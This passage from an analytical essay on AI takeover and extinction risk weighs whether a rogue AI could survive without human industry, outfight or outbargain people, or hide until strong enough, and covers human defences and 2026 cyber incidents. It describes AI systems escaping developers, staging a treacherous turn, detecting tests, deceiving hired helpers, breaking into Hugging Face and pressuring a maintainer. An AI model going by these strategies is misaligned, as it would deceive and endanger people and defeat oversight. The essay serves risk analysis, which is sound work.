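An exercise like this can show how officials reason, but it doesn't predict what would happen. It is limited evidence even about officials, because 33 of the 50 players were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Many players thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue AI, but Smith and colleagues had written a scenario in which the AI had already spread everywhere. The scenario also fixed the agents' moves in advance, so the exercise didn't test whether an AI could adapt to what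 the players did.

### Why destroying society might destroy the AI

Surviving removal is of little use to an AI system if the machines it runs on stop working. Many people doubt premise 5 because an AI system that destroyed human society would also destroy what keeps those machines running. Data centres need electricity, and most power stations need people to deliver fuel and make repairs. Chips wear out, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in the world. A single company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Each machine has more than 100,000 parts, which come from suppliers in many countries. People also have to drive the lorries, mend the roads and grow food for everyone involved.

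This is a good reason for a competent AI not to attack too early, but it offers less protection against a careless one. A system that misjudged how much it needed people could wreck society and then stop working a few months later. Survivors would still face the hazards it left behind, but their chances would be much better than if it had kept looking for them.

A common reply is that the AI could build up stockpiles first. A thousand AI chips need roughly one or two megawatts, which a small hydroelectric dam can supply. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 AI chips in 2024, faults in the chips and their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If every fault had permanently disabled a chip, about 9 per cent of the chips would have failed each year, and half would still have worked after seven years. Many of the faults were probably temporary, so the chips would probably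 last longer than this. But a dam, a cooling pump or a power cable can fail sooner than a chip, and spare parts are useful only if something can install them.

People could fit them, at least for a time. An AI system could hire workers online who never learned who their employer was, or deceive people into believing they were serving a government. This doesn't always work, as the software maintainer who refused Mythos 5's code showed. It would also get harder after a collapse, when there would be nothing to buy with money. The AI would have to give its helpers food, medicine and protection, which means keeping a small society alive. Those helpers would have access to the power switch and might work out what they were helping with. Human helpers can therefore support an AI system through a collapse, but humanity would not be extinct while they were alive, so the AI would need machines to replace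 them before it could kill everyone.

### What robots can do now

Those machines don't exist yet, although parts of the system do. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in use in 2024, including 542,000 installed that year. Most are mechanical arms that stay in one place and repeat a few movements. Fanuc, a Japanese manufacturer, has used robots to make other robots since 2001, and parts of its factory can reportedly run for 30 days without supervision. People still deliver the materials, fix the breakdowns and run the power station that supplies the electricity.

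Repair is harder to automate than production. A robot on an assembly line handles the same part in the same position thousands of times a day, whereas a repair worker may have to crawl under a flooded generator that nobody has opened for twenty years. Better AI should help robots with unfamiliar jobs, since much of the difficulty is in perceiving the situation and deciding what to do. But no industry carries out every step from mining to finished chips without human labor.

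### How fast machine industry could grow

Suppose that robots could eventually do all of this work. The time they need to grow from a starting number n to a larger number N is

T × log₂(N/n),

where T is the time they take to double. Going from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes a little over 13 doublings. The world's stock of industrial robots grew by about 9 per cent in 2024, which is a doubling time of eight years, so at that rate it would take more than a century. With a doubling time of one year it would take 13 years, and with three months a little over three.

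Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that fully automated industry could copy itself about once a year with existing physical technology, if AI did all the thinking. They expect growth to speed up as the technology improves. A 1980 NASA study estimated that a factory on the Moon, starting with about 100 tonnes of equipment, could also build a copy of itself in a year. Nobody has built such a factory, so both estimates are theoretical, and both assume that nobody is trying to stop the copying.

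The NASA design allowed the factory to import a few parts that were too difficult to make on the Moon, such as computer chips. An AI system that had destroyed human industry could not import them. If its robots each needed one chip and could make everything except chips, a stockpile of a million chips would allow it to build at most a million robots, with none left for repairs. The hardest part to make therefore matters more than the average doubling time, at least at first.

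An AI that no longer needed people would have to run its own mines, smelters and chip factories, which are much easier to find than copies of a model. These sites are large, hot and fixed in place, so satellites can photograph them and armies can bomb them. Copies hidden among millions of ordinary computers would be the hardest to remove, but they would depend on human society for electricity. To be both independent of people and hard to remove, the AI would have to defend its factories openly or make them look like somebody else's.

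### Whether waiting helps the AI or the humans

An AI system might not have to build this industry, because people may build it first. Companies have good commercial reasons to automate mines, ports, power stations and chip factories. Every job they automate reduces the number of people an AI would need after a collapse. A system could wait until they finish and then take control.

Waiting carries risks for the AI too. If a rogue system has a 2 per cent chance of discovery each month, its chance of staying hidden for five years is about 30 per cent. If the monthly chance of discovery is 5 per cent, its chance of staying hidden that long falls to under 5 per cent. A hidden system with a few stolen chips would also improve more slowly than the companies' own models, so by the time the robots were ready, it might be one of the weaker AI systems in the world.

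If a system stayed with its developer, the developer might replace it with a model that had different goals. The system could try to shape its successor, but it would have to solve in secret a problem its makers had failed to solve, which is how to give an AI the goals one intends. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI*, a forum post, argues that a system of roughly human ability might therefore choose to escape before it was ready to win. If so, people would face a weaker adversary that still needed power stations run by people.

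An AI system that nobody suspected, and whose successors happened to share its goals, would lose little by waiting to act against people. It would run on the best chips with its developer's permission, and it would have no copies to hide. Companies might even put it in charge of new robots. Delay would then help the AI, unless people used the time to look for dangerous goals in their systems.

While an AI system waits, people can also reduce what it gains by waiting. They can track where advanced chips are, fit critical machines with off switches that no software can override, and make sure that some power stations can still run by hand. Automation doesn't make an AI system self-sufficient if many different owners control the robots and people can still stop them. For now, waiting probably helps people against a system that has already escaped, since it has to hide and they don't, but it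 probably helps an AI that people still trust, as long as they keep giving it control over more of the physical world.

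## Whether a more intelligent side would win, and when it would fight

Premise 6 of the argument is that humans could not keep up with a hostile AI, even with AI systems of their own. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that if anybody builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Their chapter on the fight is titled "We'd Lose", according to the book's online *Resources for Chapter 6*.

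The argument that a more intelligent side would win doesn't depend on knowing how it would attack. AISafety.info, an introductory website, illustrates this with a game of chess against Magnus Carlsen. An amateur can predict that Carlsen will win but not which moves he will use, since anyone who could reliably predict his moves would play as well as he does. The site also compares people with chimpanzees, which are physically stronger but would lose a war against an equal number of people.

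The comparison with chimpanzees is an imperfect guide to a war between humans and AI. An unarmed person alone in a forest might well lose to one chimpanzee. People would win a war against chimpanzees with rifles and vehicles, which took many generations to develop and which someone has to manufacture. Humans also build and test AI systems and supply their electricity, while chimpanzees never did anything similar for humans. But chimpanzees are endangered mostly because people hunt them and clear their forests, even though hardly anyone has set out to exterminate them.

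AISafety.info adds that this kind of argument works only if there are very many strategies, so that a clever player can find surprisingly good ones. A child who knows noughts and crosses can draw against any superintelligence. The real world is far more complicated than chess, so it presumably contains many good strategies that nobody has thought of. Carrying them out takes intelligence and resources, and a new AI system might start with very few resources.

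### Hundreds of millions of copies

Holden Karnofsky argues that AI could win without being superintelligent. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, which he published on his blog Cold Takes in 2022, he assumes systems that can do roughly what a person working remotely can do. His argument is about how many there would be. Training such a system takes far more computing than running it, so its developer could use the same chips to run a great many copies:

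copies running for a year = computing used in training / computing one copy uses in a year.

If, in round numbers, training takes 10^30 calculations and one copy performs 10^14 a second, the developer could run a little over 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky's own estimate, for a system developed around 2036, is several hundred million. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more chips.

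The result depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. Many current models do their best work by reasoning at length, which takes a lot of it. If each copy needed 100 times as much, there would be 3 million copies rather than 300 million. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario*, a reply to Karnofsky, says his conclusion is plausible anyway and doesn't seem to need such large numbers.

Who controls the chips matters more. At first, every copy of the AI would run in data centres that people could switch off. Karnofsky accepts that this would make a takeover harder, but expects the copies to find ways around this. They might persuade people to rent servers for them, or fake their records so that they appeared to be doing the company's work. He also assumes that AI systems around the world would cooperate against humanity. If half of them helped people instead, we could no longer predict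 the winner from the size of the AI population.

### Chess with missing pieces

When two chess players are badly matched, the stronger one can "give odds" by starting with some pieces missing. Such games provide a measure of how far skill can make up for a lack of resources.

For *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, a post that also appeared on the forum LessWrong, the blogger titotal tried this against a chess program called Stockfish. Chess ratings give a player who is g points weaker than an opponent an expected score of

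1/(1 + 10^(g/400)).

titotal's rating is about 1,100 and Stockfish's is about 3,550, so titotal's expected score in an ordinary game is less than one in a million.

Later matches used versions of another program, Leela Chess Zero, that its developers had tuned for playing with pieces missing. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports three matches against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players. *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) compares slow games with blitz, in which each player has a few minutes. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong player to beat the program over a series of blitz games in which it gave up its queen for a knight.

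| Program's handicap | Program | Human side | Result for the humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen | Stockfish | titotal | Won about 90% |
| Two bishops | Stockfish | titotal | Won about 50% |
| Rook | Stockfish | titotal | Won about 2% |
| Queen | Leela | Nakamura, even faster than blitz | Drew the match |
| Queen for a knight | Leela | Jeffery Xiong, blitz | Won 20–14 |
| Rook | Leela | Nakamura, blitz | Lost 9.5–4.5 |
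| Rook | Leela | Top-50 grandmasters, blitz | 9 wins, 11 draws, 39 losses |
| Rook | Leela | 17 players, mostly below master level or just above it, slow games | 5 wins, 8 draws, 18 losses |
| Knight | Leela | Nakamura, blitz | Lost 14–2 |

titotal beat Stockfish at queen odds by avoiding blunders and swapping pieces at every opportunity. A full army is worth 39 points on the usual scale and a queen is worth 9, so titotal began with 39 points against 30, or 30 per cent more. Once both sides had swapped all their bishops and knights, it would be 27 against 18, or 50 per cent more. Equal losses therefore help the side that starts with more. titotal concludes that a large enough advantage in resources can beat any advantage in intelligence, and that people might have one if they discovered a rogue AI early.

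But Stockfish was not the best program for the test, because it chooses moves as if its opponent will find the best reply, and so sets few traps when it is losing. Leela's special versions avoid even swaps and steer towards complicated positions where people make mistakes. By late 2025, a person had to be nearly as strong as an international master, the rank below grandmaster, to break even in blitz when Leela played without its queen. Anyone who had used titotal's results to decide how big an advantage was safe would have been badly wrong within a few years.

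People did much better against the chess engine Leela when they had more time. Playing without a rook, Leela performed at a rating of 2,909 in blitz against top grandmasters, but at 2,321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. A war that involved a lot of slow physical work might also give people time to think. Even in the slow games, nobody won with a Stockfish accuracy score below 97 per cent. Practice also helped. Xiong, the only player to win the prize, had a losing record on his first day.

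For people facing extinction, a draw might be good enough. Leela Chess Zero notes that players in the prize contest could draw fairly easily by repeating moves, though this rarely helped them win the money. After Nakamura lost at rook odds, a much weaker player, Pablo Restrepo, posted three games he had drawn with the same program. He had blocked the position with pawns and then mostly moved his king back and forth, for 125 moves in one game. A draw ends a chess game, but a persistent adversary could attack again the next day.

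### Where chess misleads

The rules of chess protect the weaker player in ways that a war would not. Nobody can invent a new piece halfway through, both players can see the whole board, and they take turns. A player allowed two moves at a time could capture a well-defended queen and retreat before the opponent replied. titotal accepts that secrets, new technology and betrayal would favour the more intelligent side.

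The rules of chess also protect the program. A chess player may not unplug the opponent, ask a hundred grandmasters for help or consult another program. Real armies can do the equivalent, and titotal points out that an AI would struggle to outthink a missile heading for its servers. Chess programs become superhuman by playing millions of practice games under the same rules as real games, but an AI system couldn't practise a whole war against humanity that way.

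The matches suggest that intelligence can make up for a surprisingly large lack of resources, especially when the more intelligent side has practised competing at a disadvantage and the other side is short of time. But we can't infer from them whether the disadvantage of an AI with a few thousand stolen chips would be comparable to missing a knight or to missing every piece except the king.

### Conquests by small forces

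History has examples of small forces defeating much larger ones, but they don't establish a fixed rule. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he had captured the capital of an empire of several million people. In Peru in 1532, Francisco Pizarro took the Inca emperor prisoner with 168 men. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, argued in 2020 that such conquests are precedents for an AI takeover. The invaders had somewhat better weapons, more experience of this kind of war, and skill at exploiting local politics, but they were not superintelligent.

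Critics reply that the invading forces were not small, and that disease contributed greatly to the Spanish victories. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520 and killed the new emperor along with a large part of the population. In the final siege, fewer than a thousand Spaniards fought beside tens of thousands of local allies, many from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. The historian Matthew Restall emphasises both factors in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003). Pizarro arrived just after a civil war that began when the Inca emperor died, probably in an epidemic.

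Kokotajlo's third example partly answered the point about disease. Afonso de Albuquerque seized several major ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal between 1507 and 1515, where people were not especially vulnerable to European diseases. But he did not take the great inland states, and he failed to take Aden. Other small expeditions did far worse. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and four survived. Anyone who studies only the famous conquests will overestimate how often a small force wins.

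Cortés's dependence on allies can support either side of the argument. He couldn't have won by himself, but he showed that a clever invader can recruit an army from a divided society. Karnofsky expects AI systems to recruit people in a similar way, with threats, lies or a promise of better treatment once the AI is in charge. But the Tlaxcalans could expect to survive a Spanish victory, whereas an AI that meant to kill everyone would have to hide this from its allies for as long as it needed them. Any ally who found out would have a strong reason to change sides.

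These are also precedents for takeover, not extinction. Well over a million people still speak Nahuatl, the language of the Aztecs.

### Whether nuclear deterrents would still work

James Fearon, a political scientist, argues that nuclear weapons would protect even a weak country from one with a superintelligence. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of North Korea, which has 7 per cent of the United States' population and a tiny economy, but is very dangerous to invade because of its nuclear weapons. Cortés's opponents had no weapon that could destroy a Spanish city. To overcome a nuclear deterrent, an attacker would need either to destroy nearly all the weapons before launch or to stop nearly all of them from arriving.

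Fearon thinks countermeasures would defeat both plans. A country can disconnect its control systems from outside networks, add decoys and keep its weapons moving. It can also choose between plans by tossing a coin, and an attacker without information about the toss couldn't predict the result, however intelligent it was. A first strike would also involve thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions. If an attacker had to destroy 200 weapons and had an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each, it would destroy all of them only 13 per cent of the time. With a 99.9 per cent chance for each, it would still miss at least one weapon almost one time in five.

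He makes one exception, saying he doesn't know what could be done if AI could control the minds of generals or political leaders. He also objects to arguments that allow a superintelligence any ability consistent with the laws of physics, because no defence would count as adequate under them. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to imagine without being unlikely. Viruses, for example, were hard to imagine before modern medicine. This is a fair warning against complacency, but it gives no reason to expect AI to have any particular ability.

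Fearon writes about wars between countries and says he has no considered view on AI as an agent of its own. His conclusion about deterrence doesn't easily apply to a rogue AI. A nuclear deterrent threatens something the enemy wants to keep, usually its cities, but a rogue AI would have no cities, and its copies might be running in ours. If it wanted people dead, a nuclear war would achieve part of that aim, and the AI might not need mind control to start one. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make governments quick to launch in a crisis.

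His points about countermeasures and complexity apply better to an AI adversary. Survivors could choose their hiding places at random, as a general can choose a route. Killing everyone would be even more complicated than a nuclear first strike, and the AI could not fully rehearse it either. The AI could recover from some failures if it had time to correct them, but a plan that depended on surprise would have to work the first time.

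### Hiding until it can win

All of this assumes that people know they are in a contest. One reader of titotal's post objected that a hostile superintelligence would not let them find out until it had made sure of winning. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a treacherous turn. An AI system behaves well while it is weak, because bad behaviour would get it shut down or retrained. Its good behaviour earns it more trust and power, and it stops pretending once it is strong enough to win.

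The difficulty for people is that a friendly system and a patient hostile one would behave in the same way. Suppose that there is a chance h that a system is hostile, and that a hostile system would give itself away in any one test with probability q. If it behaves well in n independent tests, the chance that it is hostile becomes

h(1 − q)^n / (h(1 − q)^n + 1 − h).

If h is 10 per cent and q is 1 per cent, 300 clean tests reduce the chance to about half a per cent. If q is zero, the chance stays at 10 per cent however many tests the system passes. Rendall and colleagues report that leading AI systems can often detect tests and sometimes change their behaviour in response, which would lower q.

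Karnofsky compares many AI systems to a population that resents its government but doesn't revolt until it sees a real chance of winning. He thinks there would be some warning signs, but people in civil wars and revolutions can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that humans get only one try at controlling a superintelligence. They compare this with space probes, according to Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers can only imitate the conditions on Mars until a spacecraft enters its atmosphere, and the Mars Polar Lander, which cost more than $100 million, seems to have crashed because they had failed to anticipate something. Similarly, developers can test an AI system safely only while it is too weak to defeat them, but their methods must still work once it is strong enough to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares's main claim, according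 to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

Engineers sometimes succeed the first time. Viking 1, the first spacecraft that NASA tried to land on Mars, worked for six years. But a space probe doesn't try to deceive its engineers, so the comparison may understate the problem. Still, the argument is strongest if there is a sudden jump from systems that couldn't possibly win to one that certainly could.

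If AI developed gradually, many weaker systems would come first, and some might attack too early because they overestimated their chances or worried that their developers were about to replace them. If ten hostile systems each had a 20 per cent chance of attacking too early, and each decided independently, there would be an 89 per cent chance of at least one early attack. People could then learn from a failed attack while the damage was still limited. But systems trained in much the same way might not decide independently, and all ten might wait.

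The incidents of 2026 give this hopeful view some support. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, and the model that pressured a software maintainer, broke the rules while people could still stop them. They left a great deal of evidence, and the organisations involved tightened their security afterwards. None seems to have been waiting for a better opportunity. But they were trying to finish tasks, and waiting for years would not have helped them do that, so the incidents are better evidence that careless AI systems will reveal themselves than that patient ones will.

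The responses are a more direct test, and the results are mixed. Before the break-in, OpenAI's staff had wiped the agents' earlier messages without realising how much they mattered. Retraining can also remove the warning signs without removing the danger. If developers withdraw or correct every system they catch, the ones that remain will include the well-behaved systems and any that are good at avoiding detection. There is also political pressure to carry on, and Rendall and colleagues note that opponents of regulation, including the Trump administration, still cite the risk of falling behind competitors.

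Gradual development therefore makes warnings likely, but people have to recognise them and be willing to make the sacrifices that acting on them requires. Rendall and colleagues add that governments and companies might stop looking for warnings if apparent success convinced them they had solved the problem.

### When the two sides would fight instead of bargaining

An AI system that expected to win a war might still prefer to avoid one. Fighting is destructive, and most conflicts between countries end in some kind of deal. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein uses a standard political science model to ask when AI and humanity would fail to reach a deal.

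In the model, the two sides are dividing resources worth 1. A war would destroy a share d of them, and the AI would win the rest with probability w. Fighting is therefore worth w(1 − d) to the AI and (1 − w)(1 − d) to humanity. If w is 0.5 and d is 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from a war, so both would be better off with any deal that gave the AI between 0.4 and 0.6. The width of this range is always d, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal. An AI that still needed people to run its power stations would lose a lot in a war.

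Hidden information can remove the range of deals that both sides would accept. If the AI thinks it has an 80 per cent chance of winning and people think they have a 70 per cent chance, the AI will demand at least 0.64 and people at least 0.56. These add up to 1.2, so no deal can satisfy both. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI abilities are hard to measure and nobody has experience of a war like this. People might also refuse to believe that a machine could beat them. Normally a strong side can get a better deal by showing its strength, but an AI that did so too early might get itself shut down. The AI would therefore have a reason to hide its strength, which people would need to know about to bargain sensibly.

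Shifts in power can cause a war even when both sides agree about the odds. Suppose people have a 90 per cent chance of winning this year and no chance next year, and a war would settle the division for both years. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake (d = 0.2), fighting now is worth 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 to people in each year, or 1.44 in total. The best deal the AI could offer is everything this year, worth 1, because nothing would make it keep a promise about next year. People would therefore do better to attack now, and the AI, expecting this, might attack first. Rendall and colleagues similarly argue that both sides might have reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate.

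Slower shifts in power leave more room for bargaining. Goldstein worries about AI because its abilities may jump suddenly, and because some of the most important bargains would change the balance of power. For example, an AI that accepted an off switch would immediately become weaker and less able to hold people to their side of the deal.

Goldstein's remaining worry is that a war, once started, would have no limits. He uses a game to explain why limits are fragile. If both sides hold back, each gets 0.4, and if both fight without restraint, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Holding back is the better choice only for a side that thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies have often restrained themselves by settling on obvious limits, such as a coastline or a ban on nuclear weapons. These limits usually protect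 something that both sides have. An AI might have no civilians for us to spare in return for it sparing ours, and its data centres might be inside human cities.

The model covers only AI systems with roughly human-level power. Goldstein accepts that it explains little about a far stronger AI, which would no more bargain with people than people bargain with an anthill before stepping on it. The model also assumes that the two sides have something to divide. An AI that wanted most of the world's energy might settle for a large share and leave people alive, but one whose goal required everyone's death would compromise only to gain time. Premise 1 therefore assumes more than a conflict of interests.

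To make war less likely, Goldstein suggests measuring AI abilities better, limiting how fast they grow, and trading with AI systems so that peace is worth more to them. He also suggests giving them their own territory, such as Antarctica. This might create a border that both sides could respect, but it would also give an AI somewhere to build the factories it would need to stop depending on people.

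## Human defences that adapt, with and without AI

How well people could keep up with a hostile AI depends partly on the defences they build beforehand. Many defences address one known attack, as a software patch closes one flaw, but others stop every attack that relies on the same step, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. For example, London built its main sewers in the 1860s and 1870s largely to remove the smell, which many doctors blamed for cholera. The doctors were wrong, but the sewers kept filth out of the drinking water, and London has had no cholera epidemic since 1866.

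When defenders patch one flaw, an adversary only has to find another, and the defenders have to adapt again. A defence against a whole class of attacks is already working when a new attack in that class arrives, so the defenders' response time, D, is effectively zero. The attacker has to find a method outside the class, and there may not be many.

### Clean air, verified software and manual controls

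Filters, ventilation and ultraviolet lamps can remove or disable germs in indoor air even if nobody has identified the germs. These measures do little against a disease that spreads through food or water.

The equivalent for software is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification says. In 2015 DARPA invited hackers to try to take over an unmanned helicopter whose designers had verified its most important software. The hackers started with access to a less important part of the helicopter's computer system and couldn't reach the flight controls in six weeks. But a proof covers only what the specification covers. In 2018 researchers revealed flaws in most modern processors that could leak secrets even from programs without errors. Proofs have also taken a lot of work. seL4, the core of a small operating system, has fewer than 10,000 lines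 of code, and proving it correct took about 20 person-years.

Manual controls protect against attacks on the computers that normally run the equipment. In December 2015, hackers cut off power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored the power within about six hours, without needing to know how the hackers had got in. A company that had cut those engineers to save money would have had much more difficulty restoring power.

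### Buterin's case for the defenders

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI kills most people with biological weapons in 2030 and uses drones against the survivors. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objects in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that only the attacker in this story makes much use of the new technology. In the same scenario, medicine cures cancer and ageing by 2029. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install filters, lamps and sensors in our buildings.

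He thinks such measures could cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of 10 to 20. His example combines a fourfold reduction from cleaner air, a threefold reduction from people learning immediately that they are infected, and a reduction of 1.5 times from stronger immune defences in the airways:

4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18.

An outbreak grows only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. For measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, epidemiologists usually put the number at 12 to 18 when nobody is immune. Dividing that number by 18 brings it to one or less, as Buterin says, but dividing it by 10 would leave measles spreading. The three factors are also rough guesses, and they assume that nearly everyone adopts the measures.

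Buterin doesn't expect a clean victory for humans, but he argues that a high chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already held a powerful position from attacking. This argument makes sense for an AI with a lot to lose, but less so for one that expects its developer to delete it soon.

Buterin's argument has three conditions. Local authorities must run physical security without all being controlled by the attacker, which he considers a political choice. The attacker must be unable to disable all their computers at once. Software security must also favour defenders, which he expects to happen eventually because developers with good enough AI would find the serious flaws before releasing a program. (Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of software flaws reaches the same result if the number of flaws is fixed.) EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future* describes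 a May 2026 post in which he puts much of his hope in AI-assisted formal verification. He would verify the core of each system and confine the less important software around it.

The remaining condition is that the attacker doesn't control information so completely that nobody tries to resist. Buterin wants people's own devices to run AI that is loyal to them and warns them about manipulation. If time were short, he would settle for protecting politicians, officials and a few others whose decisions matter most.

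He concludes that building one dominant AI and hoping it is well behaved would be dangerous, because nobody could resist it if it were misaligned. He would rather spread capable AI widely, though he also wants to slow the arrival of superintelligence. He calls both his arguments and the scenario speculative.

### Replies from Kokotajlo and others

In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025), the scenario's lead author, agrees that a rival, well-aligned AI could foil any particular attack if it prepared the right countermeasures, and that a real war would probably be messier than the one he described. But he doubts that such a rival would exist. In the scenario, nobody learns how to make AI systems loyal, and the leading companies absorb or crush their competitors, so either there would be no second-strongest AI to install the filters, or it would be misaligned too.

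He also thinks a six-month lead would probably be too large for defenders to overcome. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of each other, but he expects that making an AI trustworthy would delay a company by more than that. Tom Davidson, whose estimates of robot growth came up earlier, replied that a six-month delay seems fine when building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would each take years.

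How much a lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If some measure of capability doubles every T months, a developer with a lead of L months is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T).

A six-month lead makes the leading AI 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Buterin told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that the ratios between AIs stay the same if they all grow exponentially, but that a small lead widens if the growth rate itself rises. The worst case is a sudden leap by one developer alone. His optimism therefore depends on AI progress being less explosive than the scenario assumes, or on the defenders having nearly the same AI as the attacker.

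Kokotajlo also objected to Buterin's preference for "armor the sheep" over "hunt down all the wolves". He argued that societies deal with murder mostly by catching murderers, because giving everyone body armour isn't practical. Yudkowsky, who had not yet read the essay, asked why, if defensive AI was supposed to stay ahead, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of delusions that chatbots had encouraged. That is a fair complaint about how slowly people deploy defences, but it doesn't show that the defences wouldn't work.

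Both men want more time. Kokotajlo has since co-written *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lawfare describes as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence. Delay would especially help with filters and manual controls, because people have to manufacture and install them.

### Whether an attacker needs to win only once

A common objection to all such plans is that an attacker needs to win in only one domain, such as biology, computer networks or persuasion, while defenders must hold every one. If there were five domains and defenders had an independent 90 per cent chance of holding each, their chance of holding all five would be about 59 per cent.

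This is true by definition if "win" means taking control of the world. In most domains, though, a successful attack does damage without giving the attacker control. The hackers who blacked out part of Ukraine for an evening in 2015 were no closer to governing the country afterwards. The agents that broke into Hugging Face got data from its servers but didn't gain control of the company. Even a terrible pandemic wouldn't by itself give an AI control of an army or a power station.

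Persuasion comes closest to giving an AI control, because a president or general it persuaded could order other people to act. But officials can refuse or delay, and they would presumably resist an order to help kill everyone more than most orders.

An AI that has caused damage could also try to gain control by threatening to cause more. This might work for a takeover, but it works poorly for extinction. People obey threats because they expect to live if they do, so the AI would have to keep most of them alive or hide its plan to kill them.

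Suppose, then, that extinction required success in three domains and the attacker had a 10 per cent chance in each. If the chances were independent, all three attacks would succeed in 0.1 per cent of cases. Defenders would need to hold only one domain, which reverses the objection. However, damage in one domain usually makes the next easier to attack. A blackout closes vaccine factories, and a pandemic keeps engineers away from substations. If the chances rose from 10 per cent to 30 and then to 50 as the damage accumulated, all three attacks would succeed in 1.5 per cent of cases, fifteen times as often.

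Defenders therefore gain a lot by preventing one failure from causing another. A vaccine factory with its own generator is useful even if the grid never fails, because an attacker can no longer count on taking down the grid to help stop vaccine production.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Cybersecurity offers the best evidence about how defenders perform when both sides have AI. In October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by about 70 per cent of websites, issued emergency patches for two flaws, known as PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run programs on a web server.

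PHP's maintainers had known about the bugs for two years, according to Ferreira (2026) in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago*. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security*, explains that the bugs were left unfixed because nobody could exploit them at the time. In 2026 the team Calif used AI to develop working attacks and reported them to the PHP Foundation. Months of secret preparation followed to get fixes to the biggest web hosts before the flaws became public.

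People caused much of the delay. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that consensus decision-making and a shortage of specialists held up work on one flaw for months. Then the flaws' identification numbers leaked, and the project had to release its patches early, on 21 October. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first known attempted attack to 17 October. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day of the release working out whether they used PHP, where to get the patch and how to check that it was installed.

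The disaster that many people expected didn't happen. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reported real attacks in late October but no mass exploitation. There was still some serious damage. Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported on 28 October that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls and broken into a network connected with the US government. Whittaker gives the secret preparation much of the credit for avoiding a disaster, but also thinks the defenders were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit. By December, Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the industry had overreacted. This is hard to settle because the outcome can look the same whether the precautions worked or were never needed.

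Another flaw became public two days after the patches, and PHP announced a fix for it only on 19 November, as *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw* (Arghire, 2026) reports. That day's updates fixed seven critical flaws, including one that resulted from an incomplete fix in October, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

A defence against a whole class of flaws might have prevented some of this. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) attributes one of the two original flaws to an error that could corrupt PHP's memory. Such errors are common in programs written in C, the language of PHP's core, but newer languages such as Rust prevent most of them automatically. Rewriting the core would be a huge job for a project short of specialists, but it would remove flaws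 that nobody has found yet.

### Who gets the strongest models first

Defenders can gain time if they get a strong model before attackers do. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Anthropic instead gave access to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and other suppliers of critical infrastructure. The model had found thousands of flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. It had also turned a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 usable attacks.

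Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic's Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) argues that AI hacking won't give attackers a permanent advantage, because defenders can automatically find, check and patch some flaws. Some systems are much harder to patch and may keep known flaws for a long time.

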